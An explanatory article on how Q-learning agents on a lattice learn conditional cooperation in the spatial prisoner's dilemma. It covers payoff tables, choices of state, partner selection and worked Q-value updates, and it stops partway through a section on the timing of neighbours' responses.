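# How Q-learning agents learn reciprocity in the spatial prisoner's dilemma

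## The game, the lattice and the learning agent

The spatial prisoner's dilemma is a model of cooperation in which many agents sit at fixed places on a grid or network and, in each round, either cooperate with their neighbours or defect. Researchers in biology, physics and economics use it to study how cooperation can last among agents that would each earn more by defecting. In some recent versions, the agents use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running score for every action in every situation. Several simulation studies report that these agents learn to cooperate among cooperators and defect among defectors, without being programmed to.

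The wording of this finding varies between papers, and so do the models behind it. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) put it most strongly in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, writing that "players learn to reciprocate", but cooperators in their model can also penalise defectors. In *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier work in similar terms but add the exception that some learners switch to defection when nearly all their neighbours cooperate. In the newest paper, *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) find that agents lean further towards cooperation as the share of cooperating neighbours grows, even without punishment. Li Chen of Shaanxi Normal University co-wrote all three papers, which use the same game and default parameters and nearly the same learning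 agent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three unconnected teams would be.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each receives the reward R; if both defect, each receives the punishment payoff P. If only one cooperates, the defector receives the temptation payoff T and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The second condition means that two players who take turns exploiting each other earn less, on average, than two who always cooperate.

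The lattice studies reduce the four payoffs to one number, the dilemma strength b, which lies between 0 and 1:

| Payoff to the row player | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 1 | S = −b |
| **Defect** | T = 1 + b | P = 0 |

Some papers write r for b, among them Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality*.

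A player earns 1 + b instead of 1 by defecting against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −b by defecting against a defector. Defecting therefore earns b more in a single round, whatever the other player does. This makes mutual defection the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation, where each would earn 1 instead of 0.

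The same payoffs describe a donation game, in which a cooperator gives up b so that the other player gains 1 + b. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analysed this game for learning agents and found that mutual defection remains the only best-response equilibrium when the game has a single round, however often the agents explore. Most of the lattice simulations use b = 0.1, a mild dilemma in which a cooperator gives up 0.1 and the neighbour gains 1.1. What agents learn there may not carry over to a harsher dilemma.

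### The lattice

In the spatial version, each agent occupies one cell of a square grid and plays with its four nearest neighbours, above, below, left and right. The edges wrap round, so the agents at opposite ends of a row or column are neighbours and every agent has four. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, use a grid of 100 by 100 cells, or 10,000 agents; Ku and colleagues use 50 by 50.

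An agent takes one action per round, and that action goes to all four neighbours. It cannot cooperate with the neighbour on its left while defecting against the one on its right. In most of the studies its payoff for the round is the average over the four games. If n of the four neighbours cooperate, a cooperator earns (n − (4 − n)b)/4 and a defector earns n(1 + b)/4. For b = 0.1 this gives:

| Cooperating neighbours this round | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting |
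|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.100 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.725 | 0.825 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.100 |

Cooperative neighbours raise the payoffs in both columns by the same amount, so the gap between the columns stays at b in every row. The payoff of a single round therefore gives an agent no reason to treat cooperative neighbours differently from hostile ones. If agents learn to do so anyway, the cause must be how their neighbours' moves correlate with their own over many rounds.

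All agents move at once, so none can react to a neighbour within a round. Each agent first chooses an action based on what it observed in the previous round, usually the number of neighbours that cooperated. The agents then play the games and collect their payoffs, and each learner revises its scores. The new pattern of cooperation and defection becomes the observation for the next round. The simulations start from random actions and random scores between 0 and 1, so there is no initial bias towards cooperation or defection. Ku and colleagues ran theirs for 2 million rounds, while the punishment model runs for at least 10 million before measurement begins.

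### Imitation and reinforcement learning

For most of its history, this field used a different kind of agent, which copies its neighbours. The founding example is Martin Nowak and Robert May's 1992 model, which *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) describes in detail. Each player on a square lattice took the same action towards all its neighbours, and after each round it adopted the strategy of its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour had earned more than it had. Cooperators survived by forming clusters, where they earned more from one another than the defectors at the edge could earn by exploiting them.

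The payoffs in the table show how this can work. Suppose a straight border separates a block of cooperators from a block of defectors. A cooperator on the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 0.725, while the defector facing it has one and earns 0.275. The defector's highest-earning neighbour is that cooperator, so it switches to cooperation. The border cooperator has a higher-earning neighbour deeper inside its block, but that neighbour also cooperates, so it doesn't switch. The cluster therefore grows by a row, even though the agents have only compared earnings and haven't responded to whether their neighbours cooperated.

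The result depends heavily on the copying rule. Roca and colleagues repeated such simulations across many games and networks and found that a lattice substantially helped cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only when players copied their highest-scoring neighbour outright. The effect was slight when each player instead picked a neighbour at random and copied it with a probability that grew with the difference in payoff. They then replaced copying with myopic best response, where each player chooses the action that would have scored highest against its neighbours' last moves. The network then made almost no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, as expected from the constant gap of b. A lattice alone therefore does not make agents cooperate if they consider only the next payoff.

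In reinforcement learning, of which Q-learning is one form, agents do not copy each other. Each agent learns from the payoffs of its own actions and needs no information about what others earn. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, consider this more realistic, since people often see what others do without knowing what they earn from it. They also cite an experiment in which imitation accounted for about 62% of strategy changes. They concede that other models of limited rationality may reproduce the same behaviour, and treat imitation and reinforcement learning as complementary.

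Geng and colleagues stress that a mechanism that sustains cooperation among imitators may fail among learners. Scale-free networks are an example. In these networks, a few agents, called hubs, have very many neighbours, and most have few. Earlier imitation models found that cooperation depended mainly on the hubs. When Ku and colleagues put Q-learners on such a network, the hubs defected almost without exception, and the cooperation that did occur came from agents with few neighbours.

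A Q-learner keeps a Q-table with one row for each state (a situation it can observe) and one column for each action. Each entry, called a Q-value, estimates how much the agent will earn in the long run if it takes that action in that state. The agent usually takes the action with the higher Q-value in the row for its current state, but with a small probability ε, called the exploration rate, it picks an action at random. ε is usually 0.01. Half of the random picks match the preferred action anyway, so the agent takes the action with the lower Q-value about once in 200 rounds.

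After each round the agent updates only the entry it has just used, moving it towards the payoff received plus a share of the best score available in the next state. The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment, and the discount factor γ sets the share, and so the weight given to the future. The lattice studies usually take α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Unlike the best-response player of Roca and colleagues, a Q-learner takes the future into account, so it can come to score cooperation above defection, and give up b in the present round, if cooperating has tended to be followed by better rounds.

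### Direct reciprocity, network reciprocity and conditional cooperation

"Reciprocity" has several meanings in writing on these models. In direct reciprocity, the same two players meet repeatedly, so each can return the other's cooperation or retaliate against defection. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) define it by this repetition in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*. Its best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* (2019) adds that the players must be able to recognise one another and remember what happened, and that an unchanging network guarantees that they will meet again.

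The lattice meets the condition of repetition, because an agent always faces the same four neighbours. But an agent that observes only how many neighbours cooperated does not meet the condition of recognition, because it cannot tell which ones did. Even if it could, it plays a single action against all four, so it could not repay them separately. Such an agent therefore cannot practise direct reciprocity in the strict sense.

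Network reciprocity is the survival of cooperators in clusters, as in Nowak and May's model. It requires no conditional behaviour, since a cluster of agents that always cooperate can survive if the copying rule favours it. Pictures of the lattice are therefore poor evidence of whether agents reciprocate. Ku and colleagues saw no obvious spatial pattern among their learners. In the punishment model, Zhao and colleagues saw clusters of cooperators form and spread among agents whose choices depended on their surroundings.

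That dependence is conditional cooperation, in which an agent cooperates more readily the more others have cooperated. An agent can respond this way to a whole neighbourhood without knowing who did what, so this is the form of reciprocity that a lattice learner could acquire. A programmer can also hard-code it, for example in an agent that cooperates only when the number of cooperators around it reaches a threshold. In their study of mixed populations, Zhao and colleagues call such threshold agents "hard" conditional cooperators and Q-learners "soft" ones. The soft type may also defect when surrounded by many cooperators, or cooperate when surrounded by few, if that brings more reward. This definition is so broad that it would fit almost any Q-table, so the claim that learners reciprocate needs a stricter criterion.

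### A test for learned reciprocity

The cooperation level f_C, the share of agents that cooperate in a round, cannot serve as that criterion because it can be high without any reciprocity. Geng and colleagues showed that learners that explore too little can settle into cooperating most of the time even in a one-round game, where they have no history to respond to. Defection is still the better action in that game, and they attribute the cooperation to biased estimates.

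The Q-table gives a more direct answer. For each state s, the cooperation preference is the difference between the two scores in that row:

ΔQ(s) = Q(s, C) − Q(s, D)

Unless it is exploring, the agent cooperates in a state where ΔQ is positive and defects where it is negative. Learned reciprocity is *graded* if ΔQ rises with the number of cooperating neighbours. It is *full* if ΔQ also changes sign, from negative among defectors to positive among cooperators. In the exception noted by Zhao and colleagues, where learners turn to defection in very cooperative surroundings, ΔQ would rise and then fall.

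The difference between graded and full reciprocity matters because an agent's action depends on the sign of ΔQ, not its size. If an agent's ΔQ climbs from −0.5 with no cooperating neighbours to −0.05 with four, its reciprocity is graded, yet it defects in all five states, so its behaviour looks like unconditional defection. In a population, the mean ΔQ can be negative in a state where a minority of agents have a positive one. If that minority grows with the number of cooperating neighbours, the population cooperates conditionally even though an agent with the mean ΔQ values would not. Both the mean and the share of agents above zero are therefore useful. In the simulations of Ku and colleagues, the mean stays below zero throughout, whereas in the punishment model it crosses zero.

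By contrast, a fixed strategy such as always defecting or always cooperating has the same preference in every state. A learner would also end up with a flat preference if its neighbours' moves were unrelated to its own. Cooperating would then lower its payoff by b and change nothing afterwards, so for an agent that observes only its neighbours, long training would bring ΔQ close to −b in every row, or −0.1 at the usual setting. If ΔQ rises or falls across the rows, either the moves of the agent and its neighbours have become linked during learning, or the agent has met some situations too rarely for their scores to settle.

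## What the agent observes and what it can do

The definition of the state, which is fixed before training, limits how reciprocal a Q-learning agent can become. The agent treats all situations that share a row of its Q-table alike, so if the state contains nothing about the neighbours, it cannot learn to prefer one action with cooperative neighbours and another with hostile ones, however long it trains.

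According to Zheng and colleagues, agents given too little information cannot make out their surroundings, while giving them too much assumes more memory and learning capacity than real people have. They consider the choice of what agents observe an open problem, because most models pay little attention to what a person in the agent's position would perceive.

The lattice studies use four main designs. Suppose an agent cooperated in the last round, and so did exactly one of its four neighbours. Each design puts this agent in a different state:

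| What the state records | States | Q-values | State in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own last action | 2 | 4 | C |
| Number of cooperating neighbours | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Number of cooperators, including the agent | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| Own last action and number of cooperating neighbours | 10 | 20 | (C, 1) |

All four cover only the last round, and none identifies the neighbour that cooperated.

### The agent's own last action

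The smallest Q-table has one row for an agent that has just cooperated and one for an agent that has just defected. Zheng and colleagues call this design self-regarding and note that early studies often used it. It is still in use, for example by Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025), in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, and in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule to improve structured cooperation* (2026). Once the agent's preferences have settled, it can play in only four ways, apart from exploration:

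| Way of playing | After cooperating | After defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D |
| Repeat | C | D |
| Alternate | D | C |

None of these depends on the neighbours. In an agent that repeats its own actions, ΔQ changes sign between the two rows, but this reflects habit rather than reciprocity.

The neighbours can still influence such an agent through its payoffs. At b = 0.1, a cooperator that earns 0.725 must have three cooperating neighbours. The agent only blends this payoff into a score, though, and doesn't keep the number of cooperators as an observation. At the usual learning rate of 0.1, one round contributes a tenth of the new score and rarely changes the agent's preference. Mangold and colleagues set the rate at 0.75, so the latest round makes up three quarters of the score and can easily reverse the preference. Their agents may therefore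 react briefly to their neighbours, until later payoffs overwrite the effect.

An agent's own last action can also help it predict its neighbours' next actions, if they respond to what it did. It would be a good clue against tit-for-tat players, but it is a poor one when the neighbours also observe only their own actions.

Mangold and colleagues use a weaker form of the dilemma, in which R = 1, S = P = 0 and the temptation payoff T = b lies between 1 and 2. The agents act one at a time in random order on a 100 by 100 grid. When every cell is occupied, few agents cooperate. Mangold and colleagues attribute this to the agents' lack of information about their surroundings, which prevents cooperators from forming clusters.

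They then left some cells empty. Cooperation rose steadily as the density of agents fell, and when only a tenth of the cells were occupied, agents chose between cooperating and defecting almost at random. If agents occupy a tenth of the cells at random, about 66% of them have no neighbours (0.9⁴), compared with about 6% when half the cells are occupied. An agent without neighbours earns nothing whatever it does, so its scores for the two actions stay equal and it picks at random. Much of the extra cooperation therefore benefits nobody, and the rise is not a sign of reciprocity.

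Mangold and colleagues also found that cooperation persisted at every temptation they tried, whereas cooperators in models with fixed imitation rules quickly die out as the temptation grows. They attribute this to agents learning that nobody earns anything once everyone defects. A simpler reason may be that S and P are both 0, so an agent surrounded by defectors earns nothing whether it cooperates or defects, and has no immediate reason to stop cooperating. With the payoffs Ku and colleagues use, S = −b and P = 0, it would lose b in every such round in which it cooperated.

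### The number of cooperating neighbours

Ku and colleagues let the agent observe how many of its k neighbours cooperated, which gives k + 1 states. With four neighbours there are 16 possible combinations of cooperation and defection, which the count reduces to five:

| Cooperating neighbours | Combinations in this state |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 |

This design suits the test for learned reciprocity best, because each row of the Q-table corresponds to one number of cooperating neighbours. However, it omits the agent's own last move. An agent that has just cooperated with four cooperators is in the same state as one that has just exploited them, so it cannot learn to continue mutual cooperation in the first case and, for example, to make amends in the second.

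The table also grows with the number of neighbours. On a scale-free network, a hub with 50 neighbours needs 51 rows. It may rarely see most of its neighbours cooperate, so the scores in the rows for those cases would rest on little experience.

*Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024) avoids this with a coarser count that has only three states: more cooperators than defectors, equal numbers, or fewer. In a public goods game, members of a group can pay into a common pool, which is multiplied by a fixed factor and divided equally among them. In a group of five, each unit paid in returns less than one unit to the contributor when the factor is below 5. The Q-learners nevertheless began to cooperate at a factor of about 3.29, where that return is only about 0.66. Agents can thus learn to cooperate from a very rough picture of their surroundings, although three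 states are too few to show how their preference changes with each additional cooperator.

### Counting the agent itself

In the punishment model, Zhao and colleagues count the agent among the cooperators, and Zhao and colleagues do the same in their study of mixed populations. If a is 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, the state of agent i is its own action plus the actions of its four neighbours:

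s_i = a_i + Σ_j a_j

This sum runs from 0 to 5. Four of its six values are ambiguous:

| State | If the agent cooperated | If the agent defected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | 0 neighbours cooperated |
| 1 | 0 neighbours cooperated | 1 neighbour cooperated |
| 2 | 1 neighbour cooperated | 2 neighbours cooperated |
| 3 | 2 neighbours cooperated | 3 neighbours cooperated |
| 4 | 3 neighbours cooperated | 4 neighbours cooperated |
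| 5 | 4 neighbours cooperated | impossible |

In state 1, either the agent cooperated and all four neighbours defected, or the agent defected and only one neighbour cooperated. These situations may call for different actions but share one state, which reinforcement learning researchers call state aliasing. The agent therefore learns a single pair of scores for both.

The consequences for reciprocity are quite specific. In the punishment model, agents on average come to prefer cooperation from a total of two upwards. Written out by the agent's own last action, this rule is:

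| Cooperating neighbours | Next action after cooperating | Next action after defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | D |
| 1 | C | D |
| 2 | C | C |
| 3 | C | C |
| 4 | C | C |

The rule is conditional because, whatever the agent did last, it switches from defection to cooperation as more neighbours cooperate. But an agent that has just cooperated needs only one cooperating neighbour to continue, while one that has just defected needs two. Behavioural researchers call this kind of pattern moody conditional cooperation, in which people respond more strongly to others' cooperation after cooperating themselves. Here the difference of one neighbour cannot count as something the agents have learned, because the state adds the agent's own action to its neighbours' and any threshold on that total produces the difference.

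Sheng and colleagues remove the ambiguity by recording the agent's own action and the number of cooperating neighbours separately. Their Q-table has ten rows, one for each cell in the two right-hand columns of the table above. An agent with this table can learn the same rule, but it can also learn to ignore its own last move, or to cooperate after defecting and defect after cooperating, so any moodiness that appears is learned.

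Learning is slower with more states. If a state occurs in 1% of rounds, an agent that takes its less preferred action once in 200 visits tries it there about once in 20,000 rounds. Even in a run of 2 million rounds, it tries that action only about 100 times in that state, while its neighbours are changing their behaviour too. In populations made up only of learners, the cooperation level is about 0.47 with six states and 0.29 with ten.

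### One action for four neighbours

An agent takes one action towards all four neighbours, so it can match every neighbour's last move only when all four made the same move. If two cooperated and two defected, cooperating also rewards the defectors, and defecting also punishes the cooperators.

The same restriction applies to the reply the agent receives. Each neighbour observes the agent's move along with those of three others that the agent does not play with. The neighbour then responds with the same action towards all four. An agent that cooperates can therefore only make its surroundings somewhat more cooperative, and it shares the benefit with agents that did nothing to bring it about.

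Cooperating can still be worthwhile. At the usual settings, it lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1 in the present round, while each additional cooperating neighbour in the next round adds 0.275, or about 0.25 after discounting. Counting only that next round, the agent recovers the loss if cooperating raises the expected number of cooperating neighbours by about 0.4, which means making each of the four about ten percentage points more likely to cooperate. Reciprocity on the lattice is thus a relation between an agent and its neighbourhood, and it can develop only if neighbourhoods respond to an agent's moves at least this strongly.

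### The neighbours' payoffs as part of the reward

Some models leave the state unchanged and instead give agents information about their neighbours through the reward, by adding the neighbours' payoffs to it. In the reputation model of Zhao and colleagues, for instance, the neighbours' average payoff gets more weight when the neighbourhood has a good reputation.

Adding these payoffs changes the game itself. Suppose the neighbours' average payoff has weight w in the reward and the agent's own payoff has weight 1 − w. With the usual payoffs, cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by b and raises the neighbours' average by (1 + b)/4. The net gain in reward from cooperating is therefore:

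w(1 + b)/4 − (1 − w)b

At b = 0.1 this becomes positive when w exceeds about 0.27. Above that value, cooperation brings the higher reward in every round, whatever the neighbours do. An agent that cooperates under these conditions does so because defection brings a lower reward, not because it is reciprocating.

*Interaction state Q-learning promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) combines both kinds of information. Each agent's state depends on its neighbours' actions, and the agent also receives information about their payoffs. Sharing payoffs significantly increased cooperation. At an appropriate strength of sharing, the lattice settled into a chessboard pattern of cooperators and defectors, each with four neighbours of the opposite type.

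The weak dilemma used by Mangold and colleagues offers one way to see how such a pattern could arise. The following table gives the single-round gain in reward from cooperating instead of defecting when the neighbours' average payoff has a weight of 0.3:

| Cooperating neighbours | Usual payoffs, b = 0.1 | Weak dilemma, b = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.013 | +0.105 |
| 1 | +0.013 | +0.028 |
| 2 | +0.013 | −0.050 |
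| 3 | +0.013 | −0.128 |
| 4 | +0.013 | −0.205 |

With the usual payoffs, the gain is the same in every row. In the weak dilemma, an agent surrounded by defectors loses nothing by cooperating and helps its neighbours, but among cooperators it gives up the full temptation payoff if it cooperates. The reward therefore favours cooperating among defectors and defecting among cooperators, as in a chessboard pattern. If the weight rises above about 0.62, cooperating brings the higher reward everywhere, so agents no longer have a reason to form the pattern. This fits the finding that the chessboard requires an appropriate strength of sharing.

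In a stationary chessboard, agents cooperate when all four neighbours defect, which is the opposite of conditional cooperation. Half the population still cooperates, more than in many populations of ordinary Q-learners. If all agents switched actions every round, each snapshot would still show a chessboard, but each agent would be doing what its four neighbours did in the previous round. Distinguishing the two cases requires the Q-tables or a record of individual moves.

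Feedback from the neighbourhood does not always work against reciprocity. In *Local and global stimuli in reinforcement learning*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a simpler learner, which keeps an action if the outcome meets a preset aspiration. Some players judged the outcome by their own performance alone, others by a signal from the whole neighbourhood. The second group was decisive for sustaining cooperation and strengthened conditional cooperation among the players around them. Jia and colleagues attribute this to direct reciprocity, but a player cannot tell from a signal about the whole neighbourhood which neighbour's actions to reciprocate.

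### Moving away and copying the best

Researchers can also give agents actions besides cooperation and defection. Mangold and colleagues added an action that moves the agent to a random empty cell next to it. Each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability, which they call the mobility rate. The agents still observed only whether they had last cooperated or defected. The temptation payoff was b = 1.4.

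Movement made little difference to cooperation, which stayed within a narrow range and was lowest when the grid was almost full or when attempts to move nearly always failed. An agent could in principle leave a hostile neighbourhood, but it could not do so selectively because its state contains no information about whether the neighbourhood is hostile.

In the next experiment, agents chose between moving and copying the role of their highest-earning neighbour. The state was the same as before, but the result of copying depends on which neighbour earns the most. An agent can therefore respond to its surroundings without observing them if one of its actions is a conditional rule. The rule here is imitation rather than reciprocity, because the agent copies defection if a defector earns the most, however many of its other neighbours cooperate.

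Copying completely suppressed cooperation at almost all densities and mobility rates, but cooperation peaked among slow-moving agents at a density of about 0.6. This is close to the percolation threshold of 0.593, above which a single cluster of occupied cells spans a large square grid. Mangold and colleagues compared fast and slow agents at this density, starting from stripes of cooperators and defectors. When every attempt to move succeeded, defectors broke up the cooperative clusters within about 110 steps. When one attempt in 100 succeeded, cooperators gathered in clusters and resisted invasion over 100,000 steps. Agents that copied mostly belonged to these clusters, while those that moved were mostly defectors, which earned more by invading the clusters.

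Finally, Mangold and colleagues added an action called "persist", which leaves the agent's role and position unchanged. Cooperation now also appeared at low mobility just below the percolation threshold, where it had been absent. In the clusters, persisting agents surrounded the copying agents and kept them from copying successful defectors. The persisting agents also benefited, because they earned more inside a cluster than alone or next to defectors. Mangold and colleagues call this symbiosis. It is a form of network reciprocity, since it depends on who is next to whom, and an agent that persists in cooperating does so whatever its neighbours do.

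### Choosing whom to play with

An agent that takes one action towards everyone can still treat its neighbours differently if it can refuse to play with some of them. *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren and Zeng, 2024) models this with 900 agents on a square lattice. In each round, an agent selects any subset of its four neighbours, then chooses one action for all its games. Two neighbours play only if they have selected each other.

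Each agent has two Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate Q-values. It uses one to choose partners and the other to choose between cooperation and defection. Both networks normally receive information about the last four rounds, including each neighbour's individual actions. A table of Q-values would be impractical because the actions of five agents over four rounds can combine in 2²⁰ ways, so the choice between cooperation and defection alone would require more than a million rows.

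The agents came to favour cooperative partners. During the first ten training episodes, pairs of cooperators agreed to play up to 77% of the time, and pairs of defectors 45%. If the two sides chose independently, these rates imply that each cooperator accepted the other about 88% of the time and each defector about 67%. Ren and Zeng found that agents avoided defectors regardless of how much the agents remembered or how strong the dilemma was.

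An agent that decides separately for each neighbour can come closer to direct reciprocity than one that takes a single action towards all of them. It can reward one neighbour by playing and punish another by refusing, based on each neighbour's own record. The model uses the weak dilemma, so a cooperator earns nothing from a defector whether they play or not. Refusing therefore has no immediate effect on the cooperator's payoff, but it denies the defector the temptation payoff. A cooperator can learn to accept other cooperators directly from its payoff, but any benefit from refusing defectors must come later, if they change their behaviour.

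Nearly the whole population cooperated up to b = 1.2. The share of cooperators then fell from 98.7% at b = 1.20 to 29.4% at b = 1.26. In a comparable model in which agents copied successful neighbours, only 54% cooperated even at b = 1.1. Agents that learned whether to cooperate but could not choose their partners also did worse. At b = 1.20, cooperators earned an average of 3.52 and defectors 1.44, so defecting was no longer the more rewarding choice once agents could refuse to interact.

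A longer memory also helped agents sustain cooperation. When b rose from 1.20 to 1.22, agents that remembered four rounds maintained their cooperation, while the cooperation level among those that remembered only the latest round fell from 0.64 to 0.19. Agents avoided defectors whatever the length of their memory, so recognising defectors cannot be the only advantage of a longer one. Ren and Zeng observed that a longer memory also led cooperators to play with one another more often early in training, which helped them form clusters.

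The reward makes it harder to credit the cooperation to partner choice alone, because it depends on more than the agent's own payoffs. It gives those payoffs more weight the more neighbours took the same action, and it subtracts the population's average payoff for the other action, weighted by the number of neighbours who took that one. If the agent's own payoff and that average are both 2, the agent receives a reward of 2 when all four neighbours acted as it did and −1.2 when they all did the opposite. The reward therefore favours conformity when payoffs are equal, which gives an agent trained on it a reason to cooperate among cooperators and defect among defectors even if no neighbour ever reciprocates.

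## How the update rule builds a preference

Tabular Q-learners on a lattice all form their preferences in the same way, by a small correction to one entry of the Q-table after each round. Christopher Watkins proposed the method in 1989, and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that under certain conditions it finds the best action in every state. Suppose an agent in state s takes action a, receives a payoff π and finds itself in state s′. It then makes this update:

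Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + γ max Q(s′, ·)]

Here max Q(s′, ·) is the higher of the two scores in the row for the new state. The expression in square brackets is called the target. With α = 0.1, the new score is nine tenths of the old score plus one tenth of the target.

### Three updates by hand

For example, an agent that observes how many of its neighbours cooperate has just seen three do so. In its row for state 3, cooperation scores 0.50 and defection 0.48. The best score in its row for state 1 is 0.30. The other settings are the usual γ = 0.9 and b = 0.1.

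In the first round the agent cooperates, as do three neighbours. It earns 0.725 and stays in state 3:

Q(3, C) = 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × (0.725 + 0.9 × 0.50) = 0.5675

In the second round it happens to explore and defects. Three neighbours cooperate again, so it earns 0.825:

Q(3, D) = 0.9 × 0.48 + 0.1 × (0.825 + 0.9 × 0.5675) = 0.5656

In the third round it goes back to cooperating, but only one neighbour does the same. It earns 0.175 and moves to state 1:

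Q(3, C) = 0.9 × 0.5675 + 0.1 × (0.175 + 0.9 × 0.30) = 0.5553

| | Q(3, C) | Q(3, D) | ΔQ(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5000 | 0.4800 | +0.0200 |
| After round 1 | 0.5675 | 0.4800 | +0.0875 |
| After round 2 | 0.5675 | 0.5656 | +0.0019 |
| After round 3 | 0.5553 | 0.5656 | −0.0103 |

The agent now prefers to defect when three neighbours have cooperated. It happened to cooperate in the third round, which went badly, so it lowered its score for cooperating. Defecting in that round would have earned it only 0.275, but the agent never compares its payoff with what the other action would have earned.

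Each update to an entry cuts the weight of its older payoffs by a tenth, so that weight halves after about seven updates. The agent takes its less preferred action only about once in 200 visits to a state, so the entry for that action can depend on payoffs from more than a thousand visits earlier.

### The constant advantage of defection

In the lattice's payoff table, defecting earns b more than cooperating in any one round, however many neighbours cooperate. So if both scores in each row of the Q-table are up to date, a preference that differs between states must come from the other part of the target, γ max Q(s′, ·), which represents expected future payoff.

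In the weak version of the dilemma, where P = S = 0, the advantage of defecting varies with the number of cooperating neighbours. A defector gains nothing extra from a defecting neighbour and b − 1 from a cooperating one. Mangold and colleagues add up the payoffs from the four games instead of averaging them, so at b = 1.4 the advantage rises from 0 when no neighbour cooperates to 1.6 when all four do. If cooperative neighbourhoods tend to stay cooperative, an agent that counted its cooperating neighbours but gave the future no weight would learn a ΔQ that falls as the count rises, the opposite of reciprocity. For ΔQ to rise with the count in the weak version, future payoff has to outweigh the growing advantage of defecting, so slopes of ΔQ from the two versions are not comparable.

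### When future payoff outweighs the cost

The condition for preferring cooperation is easiest to derive when the neighbours follow fixed rules and the state contains everything about the past that affects their next moves. The environment is then stationary, meaning that an action taken in a given state always has the same probabilities of leading to each payoff and each next state. With enough experience, every score comes to lie close to its average target. Write V(s′) for the best score in the next state, max Q(s′, ·), and E for an average over what can happen. Subtracting the average target for defection from that for cooperation gives:

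ΔQ(s) = −b + γ {E[V(s′) after C] − E[V(s′) after D]}

The agent therefore prefers cooperation when γ times the gain in next-state value exceeds b. At the usual settings, the gain must exceed 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. An agent with γ = 0 would have a ΔQ of −b in every state.

In an extreme case, all four neighbours repeat the agent's previous action, the agent's state is its own last action, and there is no exploration. After cooperating, the agent earns 1 in every future round if it keeps cooperating, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. After defecting, it faces four defectors, and its best course is to cooperate at once. It then earns −0.1 for one round and 1 in each round after that, which is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.9. Cooperating therefore raises the next-state value by 1.1, and ΔQ is 0.9 × 1.1 − 0.1 = 0.89.

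ΔQ is 0.89 in both states, however, so the agent learns to cooperate unconditionally even though its neighbours reciprocate perfectly. It would learn to reciprocate only if the future benefit of cooperating outweighed b in some states but not in others. Neighbours that cooperate only above a threshold could create this difference, because one more cooperator changes their behaviour only near the threshold.

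### The value of lasting cooperation

In their study of mixed populations, Zhao and colleagues estimated how high the score for cooperation can climb when an agent and all its neighbours keep cooperating. Their state counts the agent itself, so this is state 5. Each neighbour makes an exploratory defection with probability ε/2, and all four cooperate with probability (1 − ε/2)⁴, or about 0.980 at ε = 0.01. The estimate counts only the rounds in which they do:

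Q(5, C) = (1 − ε/2)⁴ [1 + γ Q(5, C)]

The learning rate has cancelled out, because it affects how quickly a score reaches this level but not the level itself. Solving for the score gives:

Q(5, C) = (1 − ε/2)⁴ / [1 − γ(1 − ε/2)⁴] ≈ 8.3

Zhao and colleagues found the same value in a simulation with high cooperation, but this agreement supports the estimate less than it seems to. The estimate leaves out rounds in which a neighbour explores, which amounts to assuming that one stray defection ends all future payoff. If the neighbourhood instead recovered at once, the agent would earn 0.725 in such a round and carry on as before, and the score would be about 9.9. The simulated agents also followed a fixed threshold rule, without exploring, in about a third of rounds. The simulated score must therefore reflect other losses, such as those from defections that the agents chose, which happen to roughly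 equal the payoff that the estimate leaves out.

Either figure is large compared with the cost of cooperating. In lasting mutual defection the payoff is 0 per round, so future payoff is worth almost nothing. If defecting once had a probability q of replacing lasting cooperation with lasting defection, the expected loss would be about 0.9 × 8.3 × q, which exceeds 0.1 once q is above about 1.3%. At b = 0.1 the possible loss is large enough to make cooperation worthwhile, so if learners still defect, the likelier reason is that their scores do not reflect the consequences of defecting.

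Scores this high also create a preference unrelated to the consequences of each action. All scores start between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent settles early into cooperation with four cooperators, so that its score for cooperating reaches 8.3 while its score for defecting is still 1. Even if defecting were better by b, the agent would have to try it about 41 times before the scores crossed. At one try every 200 rounds, that would take about 8,200 rounds. Until then, ΔQ is positive only because the score for defecting is out of date. In runs of a million rounds or more, this lag disappears in common states but may persist in rare ones.

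### When the neighbours' response arrives

A count of the neighbours who cooperated last round leaves out the agent's own last move, which the neighbours are about to respond to. The consequence described here is deduced from the update rule and the order of moves, not from a simulation.

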